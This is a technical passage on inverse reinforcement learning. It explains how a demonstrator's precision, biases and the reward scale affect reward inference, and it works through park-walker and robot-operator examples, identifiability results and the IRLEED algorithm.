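Their remaining proposition is that for a person who never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β̂ the learner uses. This is too strong. The published proof drops the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the reward. A walker who always takes the path fits a mud penalty of 8 better than the true penalty of 4, because at β̂ = 1 the larger penalty makes the path 95% likely instead of 73%. A weaker claim is true and nearly as useful. Under the true reward, the best choice is always at least as likely as any other, so flawless behaviour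 never incurs the exponential penalty in likelihood that a single mistake can.

In the park example, suppose the learner is deciding between the truth, that the path is better by 1, and the hypothesis that the two routes are worth the same to her. At β̂ = 10, each walk along the path doubles the odds in favour of the truth, but one mistaken walk through the field divides them by about 11,000. It therefore takes 14 walks along the path to offset one through the field, compared with two at β̂ = 1.

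Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect in a 10 × 10 grid with tiles in four colours and a goal in one corner. The reward gave each colour a number, and the learner evaluated 1,000 candidate rewards using five demonstrations from a simulated Boltzmann-rational person. They compared a learner that assumed a precision of β̂ = 1, one that was given the true precision and one that had estimated it beforehand. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means doing as well as with the true reward and 1 means doing no better than random behaviour. When the simulated person was very noisy, the learner with β̂ = 1 had much higher regret than the other two, which had similar regret. Assuming β̂ = 1 did little harm when the person was more precise than that.

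This result depends on the set of candidate rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that precision and the scale of the reward trade off, so a wrong precision for a single demonstrator can amount to only a change of scale. A learner that can shrink the reward can then still end up with the right one. But the candidates in Ghosal and colleagues' grid all have the same scale, so a learner that overestimates precision has to explain the demonstrator's mistakes by changing the relative weights until the options look nearly equal.

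### Measuring precision on a known reward

To estimate the precision β beforehand, Ghosal and colleagues told the simulated person which reward to pursue. β was then the only unknown, and the learner picked the value that made the recorded behaviour most likely. Five queries for each of four randomly chosen rewards gave 20 demonstrations, which were enough to estimate β with an average error of 0.054.

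They then tried the procedure on seven people aged 21 to 58. To make steering difficult, the researchers ran the grid at six steps a second and had the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the player didn't press a key in time. For each of five stated rewards, each person gave five demonstrations and made five comparisons, judging which of two finished routes was better, with no time limit. The researchers fitted β to the data from four of the rewards and tested the learner on the fifth, then repeated this with each reward held out in turn.

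For demonstrations, the fitted precision led to lower regret than β̂ = 1 (p = 0.02). For comparisons it made no clear difference (p = 0.34), because people answered those nearly perfectly. The benefit was largest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 35 trials come from only seven people and each person's five trials share most of their data. The procedure also requires people to pursue an assigned reward, and to do so as well as they pursue their own aims. Ghosal and colleagues call this set-up intentionally simple and leave open how to estimate β without it.

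### Why a low guess is safer, and what it costs

Without a good estimate of the demonstrator's precision, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low. A learner that overestimates precision may rule out the true reward after the demonstrator makes a few mistakes. A learner that underestimates it draws weaker conclusions from the same data, but further good demonstrations keep moving it towards rewards under which those choices were best. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some independent support. Its experiments covered four values of β, from random to optimal behaviour, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 repetitions. A slight underestimate appeared to do better than an overestimate, though the effect of a wrong value also depended on the number of demonstrations.

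Guessing too low still has drawbacks, including slower learning. If a walker has a precision of 3 and the learner assumes 0.5, the learner needs six walks along the path to become as sure as it should be after one. If it assumes a precision of zero (β̂ = 0), it learns nothing from any number of walks.

In the grid simulations, underestimating precision barely changed regret but increased the squared distance between the inferred and true weights. Ghosal and colleagues explain that quite different reward values can lead to the same behaviour, but those rewards may lead to different behaviour if the robot moves to another grid.

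A learner that chooses its own questions can also choose poorly if it assumes the wrong precision. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with a precision of 0.1 in demonstrations, 10 in comparisons and 1 when pressing an emergency stop. Assuming a precision of 1 for all three hides that this person's comparisons are by far the most informative. Choosing questions using the correct precisions made a large difference in this case.

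Guessing low also fails to protect trade-offs between demonstrators. In the safety example, the learner assumed a precision of 1 for the careful operator, whose true precision was 3, and this tripled the apparent value of safety. Even if it had assumed the correct precision of 0.5 for the other operator, speed would have its true value of 1 and safety would still have a value of 3, so the robot would still give up two units of speed for one of safety. When several demonstrators contribute to one reward, the ratios between their assumed precisions have to be right, because lowering only one estimate changes the trade-offs, while lowering them all by the same factor just rescales the reward.

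### When pooling does little harm

If both operators in the safety example face both kinds of choice equally often, then in the pooled data they choose the safer option in 79% of the safety choices and the faster option in 79% of the speed choices. The inferred values of safety and speed are both 1.3, so their ratio is correct and the robot accepts the trade. The operators still differ in skill as much as before, but the difference now affects safety and speed equally.

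Even here the correction is complete only because the two units have equal value. If a unit of safety is worth 2, the operators choose the safer option 86% of the time in the pooled data, from which a learner with β = 1 infers a value of 1.85. Safety then looks 1.4 times as valuable as speed when it is twice as valuable. Most of the errors in the pooled data come from the careless operator, whose choices make any two options look closer in value than they are. The learner correctly ranks safety above speed, but it would give up a unit of safety for one and a half units of speed when it should require at least two.

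Pooling also wastes information, since it gives a careful demonstrator's choices no more weight than a careless one's. This loss can be serious when there are few recordings, but it hardly matters when there are many. Additional demonstrations can even help when they are mediocre. *SR-Reward* (2025) reports that, for simulated walking robots trained with a learned reward, mixing mediocre demonstrations with expert ones caused no significant drop in performance relative to robots trained on the true reward. On one of the harder robots, it raised the return. This result, too, concerns only behaviour in the demonstrated task.

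In Beliaev and Pedarsani's grid simulations, naive pooling could still produce good policies from demonstrators with low precision, but as reward biases grew, it fell behind their own method, which estimates each person's precision and bias. The gap was largest when the biased demonstrators were also precise. Random errors partly cancel, but a precise person with the wrong objective repeats the same error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, the inferred reward carries over to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would. The error from that mistake remains however many demonstrations the learner collects.

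## When skill and reward can be told apart

More recordings would not have corrected the six-to-one exchange rate between safety and speed. With unlimited recordings, the learner would know exactly how often each demonstrator takes each action in every state they reach. A quantity is *identifiable* if these frequencies determine it. Precision and reward are sometimes identifiable separately and sometimes only in combination.

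### One noisy demonstrator

A visitor who takes the path on 95% of her trips has log-odds of about 3 in its favour. In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds equal her precision β times the difference in value between her options. She may have a β of 3 and a difference in value of 1, or a β of 0.5 and a difference of 6. Watching her in other states doesn't help, because doubling the reward function doubles every difference in value, and halving β cancels the change everywhere. We can therefore infer only the product βθ from her behaviour, where θ is the vector of feature weights in the reward, and not β or θ separately.

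This tie is mostly harmless, because a wrong β only rescales the reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in every environment.

The scale does matter for some uses. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* scores policies by their reward plus a bonus for randomness, and on that measure the loss grows with the square of the relative error in β. Suppose the visitor has a precision of 3 and the learner assumes 1. The learner then estimates the path's advantage as 3 instead of 1, and a policy trained at a precision of 1 takes the path 95% of the time instead of 73%. It earns more of the true reward but a smaller bonus for randomness. The scale also matters when a robot adds one person's reward to another's or weighs it against a cost in money.

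### Several demonstrators who share a choice

Suppose that several demonstrators act on the same reward and none of them has a bias. The scale of the reward still can't be determined, but the ratios between the demonstrators' precisions may be identifiable. They were not identifiable in the safety-and-speed example, where the learner's figures, 3 for safety and 0.5 for speed, were each a precision times a value. That gives two equations with four unknowns. The two missing facts are the scale of the reward, which is harmless not to know, and the exchange rate between safety and speed.

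A third choice that both operators face can supply the missing conversion factor. For example, each operator might also park the robot in one of two charging bays, where the better bay's reward is 0.4 higher.

| Choice | Careful operator | Log-odds | Careless operator | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer option | 95% | 3 | not observed | |
| Faster option | not observed | | 62% | 0.5 |
| Better bay | 77% | 1.2 | 55% | 0.2 |

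The bays differ in value by the same amount for both operators, so dividing 1.2 by 0.2 cancels that amount and leaves the ratio of the operators' precisions, six to one. The learner can set the careless operator's precision to 1 and the careful operator's to 6. Safety is then worth 3/6 = 0.5 and speed 0.5/1 = 0.5, which are equal, as they should be. The robot now accepts two units of speed for one unit of safety, and it can do so without learning the true precisions, which are 3 and 0.5.

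The learner can compare operators who face different choices, as long as it can work out, from each person's record, that person's precision times the value of the same difference in features. For example, one operator might choose between safe and unsafe routes and, separately, between quiet and noisy ones, while the other chooses only between routes that are both safe and quiet and routes that are neither. The learner can then compare the sum of the first operator's two log-odds with the second operator's log-odds. The difference must also have a nonzero value, because if the two bays were equally good, both operators would pick at random and their records would not show who is more precise. In a larger group, the comparisons can form a chain, so a veteran and a trainee who share no choices can be compared through a third driver whose choices overlap with both.

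Overlap guarantees an answer only with unlimited data. To estimate the careless operator's log-odds of 0.2 with a standard error of 10% of that value, the learner needs about 10,000 choices of bay. For the careful operator, about 390 are enough. If the better bay were worth 1 more than the other, these figures would fall to about 1,700 and 250. But if it were worth 4 more, the careful operator would pick the wrong bay only about once in 160,000 attempts, and the learner would have almost no errors from which to estimate that operator's precision.

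The calculation also assumes that each operator is equally precise in every kind of choice. This can be tested if the operators share more choices than the calculation needs. For example, if both also faced the safety choice, it should give the same six-to-one ratio. A different ratio would mean that skill varies with the task or that the operators are not pursuing the same reward.

### When each demonstrator may have a bias

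Beliaev and Pedarsani's model lets demonstrator i act on θ + b_i, the true weights plus a personal bias. In their derivation, Beliaev and Pedarsani fold the precision into the reward, which gives

u_i = β_i(θ + b_i).

The policy depends on these quantities only through u_i, so even unlimited data can reveal no more than u_i about demonstrator i. With k features and N demonstrators, the data determine at most kN numbers. The unknowns are the k true weights, the kN entries of the biases and the N precisions, which is k + N more than the data can determine. Two demonstrators and two features give four knowns and eight unknowns. A third demonstrator would add two knowns and three unknowns, so recruiting more demonstrators widens the gap.

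For any weights θ and any positive precisions β_i, setting the biases to b_i = u_i/β_i − θ makes the model reproduce every demonstrator's behaviour exactly. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward maximises the likelihood and note that the maximiser is not unique. When the biases are unrestricted, every reward maximises the likelihood.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects IRL with a related literature in economics, describes IRL algorithms as different principles for choosing among rewards that fit equally well. It gives the widest-margin rule as an early example. Beliaev and Pedarsani's penalty on large biases is another such principle, but it works only if the scale is fixed. Multiplying every precision by 10 and dividing θ and the biases by 10 leaves every u_i unchanged but cuts a squared penalty to a hundredth of its value. Without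 a fixed scale, the learner can therefore keep lowering the penalty by shrinking the reward towards zero.

The answer then depends on how the learner fixes the scale. Ann acts on weights of 8 for the café and −4 for mud, and Ben acts on 8 and 0. A learner that knows both precisions minimises the squared biases by averaging these weights, which gives 8 and −2. At those values the path and the field are tied on muddy days. A learner that must estimate the precisions gets about −1.8 for mud if it fixes the café's weight at 8, and the equivalent of about −1.9 if it fixes the sum of the squared weights. With either estimate, the planner goes through the mud.

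Adding demonstrators does not remove an error that they all share. When the learner knows the precisions, its estimate is the true reward plus the average bias. If every visitor underrates the mud by 3, it therefore finds a weight of −1, with a perfect fit and no penalty to pay. (Kim and colleagues avoid having to choose a split by keeping every reward that is consistent with a stated limit on each demonstrator's loss.)

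### Why simplicity does not settle it

Perhaps a learner could avoid such assumptions by looking for the simplest explanation of what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann, who divide a person into a reward and a planner, argue that it cannot. Their argument has four premises:

1. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.
2. A learner therefore needs some reason other than fit to prefer one pair of planner and reward over another.
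3. Some absurd pairs are about as short to describe as any pair that fits.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable takes longer to describe.

It follows that a learner that prefers short descriptions will prefer an absurd pair.

Any reward fits an observed policy, because some planner would produce that policy whatever the reward. Choosing between rewards therefore requires a prior over planners, since the probability of a policy under a given reward depends on how likely each planner is.

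To show that absurd pairs are short, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. No pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. Turning the policy into an absurd pair takes only a few more lines, for example by setting the reward to zero and having the planner output the policy whatever the reward is. The true pair can also be made absurd by reversing the sign of the reward and adding an instruction to the planner to reverse it back. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer, but it describes someone who wants the opposite of what the demonstrator wants and always fails to get it.

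The claim that the reasonable pair is long is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of every such effect and explain why this one seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that one person's view of what is rational can change after a discussion. A reasonable pair must therefore contain information that isn't in the policy.

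The argument can survive without the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair were as short as the absurd ones, they would tie on simplicity, so simplicity still wouldn't select the reasonable pair. The phrase "about as short" is a weaker part of the argument, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit of length halves a pair's probability, and a gap of only 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million. Which pair gains from a gap that small can depend on the programming language, but this gives no reason to expect the gap to favour the true pair.

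Armstrong and Mindermann respond to several proposals for using simplicity to identify the right planner and reward. One counts a program's running time as well as its length, but a planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy does, so this doesn't exclude it. Another requires the planner and the reward to be equally complex, which excludes the three absurd pairs that fitted Ben. A learner can still meet this requirement by using one absurd pair in some states and a different one in the rest, with the split chosen to balance the complexity.

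Examining a person's internal decision process is more promising. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. If she judges by the cards, she expects to win, and calling suggests that she wants the money. But she may judge by Bob's manner and expect to lose, in which case calling suggests that she wants to flatter him by letting him win. These two rewards are exact opposites. An observer who could read her decision procedure could tell which one she was pursuing, but only by knowing what each part of the procedure represents, and the parts of a human brain aren't labeled.

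People often agree when they judge one another's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share assumptions about what people want and how they fail, beyond a preference for simplicity.

The argument is weaker against learners that make stronger assumptions. A Boltzmann model with positive precision and no bias excludes all three absurd pairs, because such a demonstrator responds to the reward, looks ahead and favours the better option. But this model cannot describe Ben. Giving every demonstrator an unrestricted bias fixes that, but it also restores the first premise, since any shared reward will again fit. A learner therefore needs a model that covers the mistakes people make but still excludes most rewards.

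### Assigned rewards and trusted demonstrators

Ghosal and colleagues assign people a reward to pursue and measure their precision as they pursue it, which provides information from outside the ordinary demonstrations. Knowing all N precisions reduces the shortfall in the counting argument from k + N to k. The remaining shortfall comes from the shift between the shared reward and the biases.

Assigning each person two different rewards could also reveal their bias, if they add the same bias to any reward they receive. Subtracting one record from the other removes the bias and leaves β_i times the known difference between the assigned rewards, which gives β_i and then b_i. But this assumption is strong. If Ben never notices mud, his bias is +4 when the assigned mud weight is −4 and +8 when it is −8. People may also follow an assigned reward faithfully, then return to their own mistaken idea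 of the task when the assignment ends.

A demonstrator known to be unbiased is even more useful. If Ann is one, the learner can recover the weights up to scale from unlimited data on her walks alone. With limited data, the other demonstrators' walks could still help reduce random error. The evidence that Ann is unbiased has to come from something other than her walks.

### Several environments

So far the reward has been a weighted sum of a few features, and the demonstrators' choices have been varied enough to reveal the weights. If the reward can be any function of states and actions, one demonstrator leaves much more open, even when the learner knows β and there is no bias. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that every reward of the form

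r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces the policy π. Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and v can be any function of the state. An environment with S states and A actions has SA rewards to find. A policy supplies only S(A − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. One free number per state remains, and it is the potential shaping from the park, with v = −Φ.

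A second environment, or a second discount factor, can remove this freedom. In the park, the bonus of 5 for stepping into the field and the penalty of 10 for leaving it cancel only because the discount factor is 0.5. For a more patient walker with a discount factor of 0.9, the later penalty counts as 9, so the muddy route loses 4. She would avoid the field more under the shaped reward than under the true one, so the learner could tell from her walks which reward is right. To do this, the learner must know both discount factors.

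Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments are enough to recover the reward up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into something a computer can check. The rewards inferred from the two environments have to agree for every state and action, which gives SA equations in 2S unknown values. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if 2S − 1 of these equations are independent. (The constant is harmless in their setting, where every policy goes on collecting it forever. In the park, where trips end, it could make a longer route look better.)

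Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them passed the test. They also recovered the reward in a grid of 100 squares by changing either how often moves went astray or the discount factor. These experiments started from exact policies. When transition probabilities are estimated, a pair that should fail the test can appear to pass, so they also derived a margin by which the estimated equations must pass.

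Their equations give both demonstrators the same precision. If the precisions differ and the learner doesn't know them, their ratio is usually still identifiable. A wrong ratio can fit the data only if the true reward is the sum of a shaping term for one environment and a shaping term for the other. This happens in one ordinary case, when two people act in the same environment with different discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and the reward depends only on the state. If v = γ₂w for one person and v = −γ₁w for the other, the v-terms of the formula above sum to (γ₂ − γ₁)w(s), which can equal any such reward. The learner then can't use the difference in discount factors to separate precision from reward, unless it knows to exclude rewards that depend on the action.

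Other parts of the reward stay hidden no matter how many environments we observe the demonstrator in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for *exogenous* variables, such as the weather, which the demonstrator's actions don't affect. A visitor to the park may love or hate rain, but her choices don't reveal which, because they don't change how much rain she gets.

A learner can sometimes plan well without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues also give a test for whether every reward that fits the observed environments leads to the best policy in a new one. They tried it on a 400-state grid in which wind pushed the traveller around. Data from four demonstrators who had faced different wind patterns were enough to plan for other wind patterns, although the reward was never identifiable. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, also with 400 states, the data supplied only 552 of the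 799 independent equations needed to identify the reward. Once the learner was told that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, it could identify the weights exactly.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) suggests collecting such data on purpose, for example by asking a driver to cross several kinds of terrain. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a rule for choosing the environments in which to request demonstrations. The learner cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In simulations, this method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. It assumes that the learner knows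 the demonstrator's precision.

None of this separates a bias from the true reward. If Ben ignores mud in every park, watching him in more parks only makes us more certain of θ + b, which is what he acts on.

### What mistakes reveal

A flawless walker takes the path whether the penalty for mud is 4 or 400. A walker who sometimes errs takes it more reliably when the penalty is larger, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how strongly she prefers the path. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that the difference in how much these two kinds of choice reveal about the reward can be as large as possible. It constructs problems with one state and two actions in which perfect choice reveals nothing about which of many rewards is the true one, while the exact choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational person reveal it completely.

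The proof assumes that the learner knows β, the demonstrator's precision. If β is unknown, how often she picks one option over another doesn't show how strongly she prefers it, because doubling β and halving the rewards leaves that frequency unchanged. But two choices by the same person are enough to compare the strengths of her preferences. If her log-odds are 3 for one choice and 1 for another, the difference in reward is three times as large in the first, whatever the value of β.

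With limited data, a person's choices are most informative about the relative size of a preference when the person makes some mistakes. If the person chooses correctly with probability p, the information from a choice is proportional to x²p(1 − p), where x is the log-odds of choosing correctly. This is greatest when x is about 2.4, which means the person is right about 92% of the time. The choices are less informative when mistakes are too rare to estimate their rate well, or so common that the person is close to guessing.

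Chan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people in 20 random environments with 10 states and 64 candidate rewards. Besides Boltzmann noise, the people had systematic faults such as optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control over chance events. The learner knew the fault and its exact degree. For every fault except a distorted perception of gains and losses, the learner inferred the reward better from people with at least one degree of the fault than from people who chose perfectly. Optimism helped most, ahead of the illusion of control and Boltzmann noise.

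In a separate simulation, a driver merged into traffic under one of four rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four rewards led to much the same manoeuvre. The learner's log loss, which is lower when it gives the true reward a higher probability, was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 from guessing among four equally likely rewards. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a driver with a strong preference for speed went off the road to overtake, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

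Results from a second algorithm, which returned a single estimate of the weights, show that good performance can be weak evidence of an accurate reward estimate. With the seven-step driver, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights was 0.35, where 1 means they have the same proportions, but acting on the estimated weights earned a normalised return of 0.86. With the three-step driver, the similarity was 0.999 and the return was 0.94.

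These gains depend on the learner having a good model of the mistakes. When it treated people with systematic faults as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than its prior beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person who heads for a small nearby reward may not have noticed a larger one further away, but a Boltzmann learner infers that the larger one is worth little more to her. An approximate model was often good enough. The learner usually did better than it would have by assuming Boltzmann noise, even when it had the right kind of fault but the wrong degree, or confused two forms of short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly so that their behaviour reveals more about what they want, but they had not tried this with real people.

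## Estimating each demonstrator's skill together with the reward

Chan and colleagues gave their learner the type and degree of each simulated person's error. When the demonstrators' skill is unknown, the learner has to estimate the degree from the same recordings it uses to infer the reward.

Estimating a demonstrator's skill is easy if the task is known. In *Incremental Estimation of Users’ Expertise Level*, Carreno-Medrano, Dahiya and colleagues (2019) estimated the skill of people who were trying to complete a given task as well as possible. They represented each person's skill as a single number, based on how far the person's actions were from optimal, and updated it as more actions came in. Without a given task, the skill and reward estimates depend on each other, because the learner needs the reward to judge how good an action is and the person's skill to judge how much the action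 reveals about the reward.

### A joint posterior for one person

In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020), Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić treat the reward weights θ and the precision β as a pair of unknowns and apply Bayes' rule to the pair:

P(θ, β | D) ∝ P(D | θ, β) P(θ, β).

Here D stands for the recordings and P(θ, β) is the prior. The likelihood P(D | θ, β) is the product of the probabilities that a maximum-entropy policy with weights θ and precision β gives to the recorded actions. Ramachandran and Amir's posterior covered only the reward and required β as an input.

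The discrete version starts from lists of candidate rewards and candidate skill levels. For each combination, the learner computes the policy, finds the likelihood of the recordings and multiplies it by the prior. It then divides each result by the total so the probabilities add up to 1. The learner's belief in a reward is the sum of that reward's probabilities across all skill levels.

For example, suppose a walker makes 16 trips in the park where the field is muddy one day in four. On the 12 dry days she always takes the field. On the 4 muddy days she takes the path twice and the field twice. The learner considers two possible rewards. Under one she minds mud, with weights of 2/3 for the café and −1/3 for mud (the same proportions as 8 and −4), and under the other she doesn't, with weights of 1 and 0. The learner also considers two precisions, 4 and 24, and starts with all four combinations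 of reward and precision equally likely.

| | Precision 4 | Precision 24 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds mud | 2% | 63% | 65% |
| Doesn't mind mud | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| Total | 7% | 93% | 100% |

A walker who minds mud and has a precision of 24 takes the worse route on 12% of her trips, or about twice in 16, which matches the recordings. If she didn't mind mud, she would take the path only 5% of the time at the same precision.

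A learner that wrongly fixed the precision at 4 would instead put the probability that she minds mud at only 33%, because a careless walker who doesn't mind mud could easily have taken the path twice by accident. Fixing the wrong reward also distorts the estimate of skill. If the learner assumes she doesn't mind mud, her two trips along the path look like errors, and the probability that her precision is 24 falls from 96% to 86%.

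The absolute values of the weights in this example add up to 1. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues impose this condition to fix the scale of the reward, which the recordings don't determine. To meet it, we divide Ann's weights of 8 and −4 by 12 and multiply her precision of 1.1 by 12, which gives 13.2.

This makes precision hard to compare between people with different rewards. Suppose another walker has weights of 8 and 0 and the same precision of 1.1. Rescaling divides her weights by only 8, so it multiplies her precision by 8, giving 8.8. The two walkers' precisions were equal before the rescaling and differ after it, although neither walker changed her behaviour. When two people have different aims, part of any gap between their estimated precisions can therefore come from the choice of scale.

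The choice of prior can also affect the skill estimates. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues measure skill by temperature, the inverse of precision. A uniform prior over temperatures from 0.01 to 10 puts about 90% of its probability on precisions below 1, whereas a uniform prior over the corresponding precisions, from 0.1 to 100, puts about 99% above 1. With few recordings, the first prior biases the estimates toward low skill and the second toward high skill.

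The sampling version replaces the lists with a search over all normalised weights and skill levels, which avoids the risk that the true reward is missing from the list. A typical sampler proposes a small change to the current weights and skill levels. It accepts the change if the posterior probability rises, and sometimes if it falls, so in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its probability. But the learner must solve the planning problem again for each new set of weights, whereas the discrete version can compute all its policies before seeing any recordings.

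### Simulated and real drivers

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues tested joint inference on 300 simulated instances for which they knew the true reward and skill. They also tested the effect of fixing one of the two at a wrong value and estimating only the other.

Joint inference was weak for low-skill demonstrators, the people whose skill most needs estimating, because their choices carry little information. If two options differ in value by 1, a learner needs about 80 times as many choices from someone with a precision of 0.1 as from someone with a precision of 1 to estimate that difference equally accurately, even if it knows both precisions. It needs more if it has to estimate the precision too.

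In the test on real users, six people each steered the warehouse robot once on a map they had drawn themselves. One run per person is very little data, since even a rough grading of simulated demonstrators took about five runs each. The maps show what each person wanted, but each person's true precision is unknown. The test shows that the method can produce estimates from human data, but gives only weak evidence that the estimates are right.

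### A shared reward and individual biases

Carreno-Medrano's learner is meant to learn one person's own objective. Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators, or IRLEED, combines recordings from many people on the assumption that they share a true reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani published it in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025.

IRLEED gives demonstrator i a precision β_i and a reward bias b_i. If f(s, a) is the vector of features of an action, the demonstrator acts on the reward (θ + b_i)·f(s, a), and the policy is

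π_i(a | s) = exp(β_i (Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))), with V_soft(s) = (1/β_i) log Σ exp(β_i Q_soft(s, a′)).

Because β_i appears inside V_soft, demonstrators plan as if they will keep making mistakes at their own rate. It also makes the policy identical to an ordinary maximum-entropy policy with weights β_i(θ + b_i), so Beliaev and Pedarsani can reuse the standard results. IRLEED reduces to naive pooling when every bias is 0 and every precision is 1. If there are no biases and no model of how actions lead to new states, it reduces to ILEED, the method of *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), which learns a policy without a reward.

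IRLEED looks for the values of θ, b and β that make all the recordings most likely together. The joint log-likelihood is

L(θ, b, β) = Σ_i Σ log π_i(a_t | s_t) + constant,

where the inner sum runs over every recorded step of demonstrator i. The constant covers the chance events in the environment, which don't depend on the unknowns.

To increase L, the learner compares the feature expectations in each person's recordings, μ̂_i, with those that the current model predicts for that person, μ_i. The gradients are:

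- for the shared reward: Σ_i β_i (μ̂_i − μ_i)
- for the bias of demonstrator i: β_i (μ̂_i − μ_i)
- for the precision of demonstrator i: (θ + b_i)·(μ̂_i − μ_i)

The reward update moves the shared weights towards features that the demonstrators collect more often than predicted, and precise demonstrators count for more. The bias update moves one person's bias towards the features that this person collects more often than predicted. The precision update compares the return in the person's recordings with the return the model predicts, both measured under the reward that the person seems to be pursuing. If the recorded return is higher, the person is more careful than the current β_i implies, and β_i rises.

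The learner alternates between computing each person's policy from the current estimates and adjusting the estimates along these gradients. If the environment's dynamics are known, it can calculate the policies and feature expectations directly. Otherwise it has to learn the policies by trial and error and estimate the feature expectations from simulated runs.

### The updates for Ann and Ben

Ann slips on a quarter of her trips, and Ben never slips but ignores mud. Suppose the learner starts at the true weights of 8 and −4, with no biases and a precision of 1 for both walkers. Its model then predicts the same behaviour for Ann and Ben.

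| | Café | Mud | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 0.202 | 0.034 | 1.48 |
| Ann's trips | 0.203 | 0.031 | 1.50 |
| Ben's trips | 0.250 | 0.125 | 1.50 |

Ann's feature expectations are close to those predicted, so her bias hardly moves. Ben's are higher than predicted, by 0.048 for the café and 0.091 for mud, and his bias moves in that direction. The precision gradient is 0.019 for both because their average returns are equal, so at this point only the biases distinguish someone who slips from someone who doesn't mind mud.

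The shared reward also moves, because its gradient is the sum of the two bias gradients, which is +0.049 for the café and +0.089 for mud. The mud penalty therefore starts to shrink even though it was correct. Ben's bias and the shared reward can explain his trips equally well, so the gradients adjust both.

The order of the updates therefore matters. In their grid experiments, Beliaev and Pedarsani fitted the shared reward until it converged, then updated the biases and precisions, and repeated the procedure for two iterations. In the park, starting again with no biases and precisions of 1, the first fit would end at the pooled weights of 15.6 and −2.9, under which a planner walks through the mud. If the learner then fitted the biases completely, every μ̂_i would equal μ_i, so the gradient for the shared reward would be zero and the reward would stay at its pooled value. To correct the reward,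 the learner has to update it again before the biases account for all the differences.

Even then, the correction can go in the wrong direction. Under the pooled weights, the model predicts an average return of 3.30 for both walkers, but Ann's trips earn 3.07 and Ben's earn 3.53. The first precision update therefore lowers Ann's precision and raises Ben's. Ann appears careless because her trips don't fit a reward that Ben's trips have already distorted. If the learner takes a small step in this direction and then updates the shared reward, the reward moves further towards Ben's.

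The same mechanism helps when most demonstrators are roughly right, because the pooled reward is then close to the true reward. A demonstrator with an unusual bias may score poorly under the pooled reward and lose influence. However, a precise demonstrator who shares a mistake with the majority gains influence.

### The neural version

The linear version needs hand-written features and, by the counting argument, lets the learner set the shared reward to zero and explain all the demonstrations by bias. To address both problems, Beliaev and Pedarsani replace the weighted sums with neural networks and penalize the squared outputs of the bias networks. For each demonstrator, the learner raises the reward of the recorded actions and lowers the reward of the actions predicted by its current model of that person. It multiplies both changes by the person's precision.

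The penalty determines whether the learner attributes a difference between two people to precision or to bias. If one person's reward appears to be half the shared reward for every feature, the learner can account for this by halving the precision, which incurs no penalty. If the person gives the features different relative weights, changing the precision can't account for the difference, so it has to appear as bias. For Ann and Ben, the learner therefore attributes the difference in how often they make mistakes to precision and the difference over mud to bias, but it still has to divide the difference over mud between the shared reward and each person's bias.

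Learning a reward with neural networks would normally require training a new policy after each change to the reward. Inverse soft-Q learning, or IQ, avoids this by training a single network for Q_soft, from which both the policy and the reward follow. Since Q_soft is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the reward is

r(s, a) = Q_soft(s, a) − γ × (average V_soft of the next state).

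IRLEED extends IQ by giving each demonstrator a precision and a second network. This implementation adds the second network's output to Q_soft instead of to the reward. Small biases in the reward can add up to a large bias in Q_soft. With γ = 0.99, a demonstrator who overrates the reward by 0.01 at every step on a road overrates the value of a very long stay there by about 1. Penalising the bias in Q_soft therefore penalises errors that build up over time most heavily, and it favours a different shared reward from penalising the bias in the reward.

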